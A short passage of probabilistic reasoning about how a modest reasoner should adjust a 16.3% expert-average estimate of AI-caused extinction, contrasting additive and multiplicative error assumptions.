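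A modest reasoner at 16.3% needs evidence that the experts' errors tend to be in one direction before raising or lowering that estimate, because ignorance alone doesn't favor either. The record on AI progress suggests that estimates which assume slow progress are too low, while the overrepresentation of worried people suggests that some averages are too high. We don't know how large either effect is for extinction, so there is no good basis for subtracting one from the other.

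Even if the average is as likely to be too high as too low, the right credence depends on how far off it could be in each direction. If the right probability is equally likely to be 10 points above 16.3% or 10 points below it, the credence should stay at 16.3%. If it is equally likely to be three times as high or a third as high, the possibilities are 48.9% and 5.4%, and the credence should rise to about 27%. Someone who settles on 16.3% is therefore assuming that the possible errors balance in percentage points.
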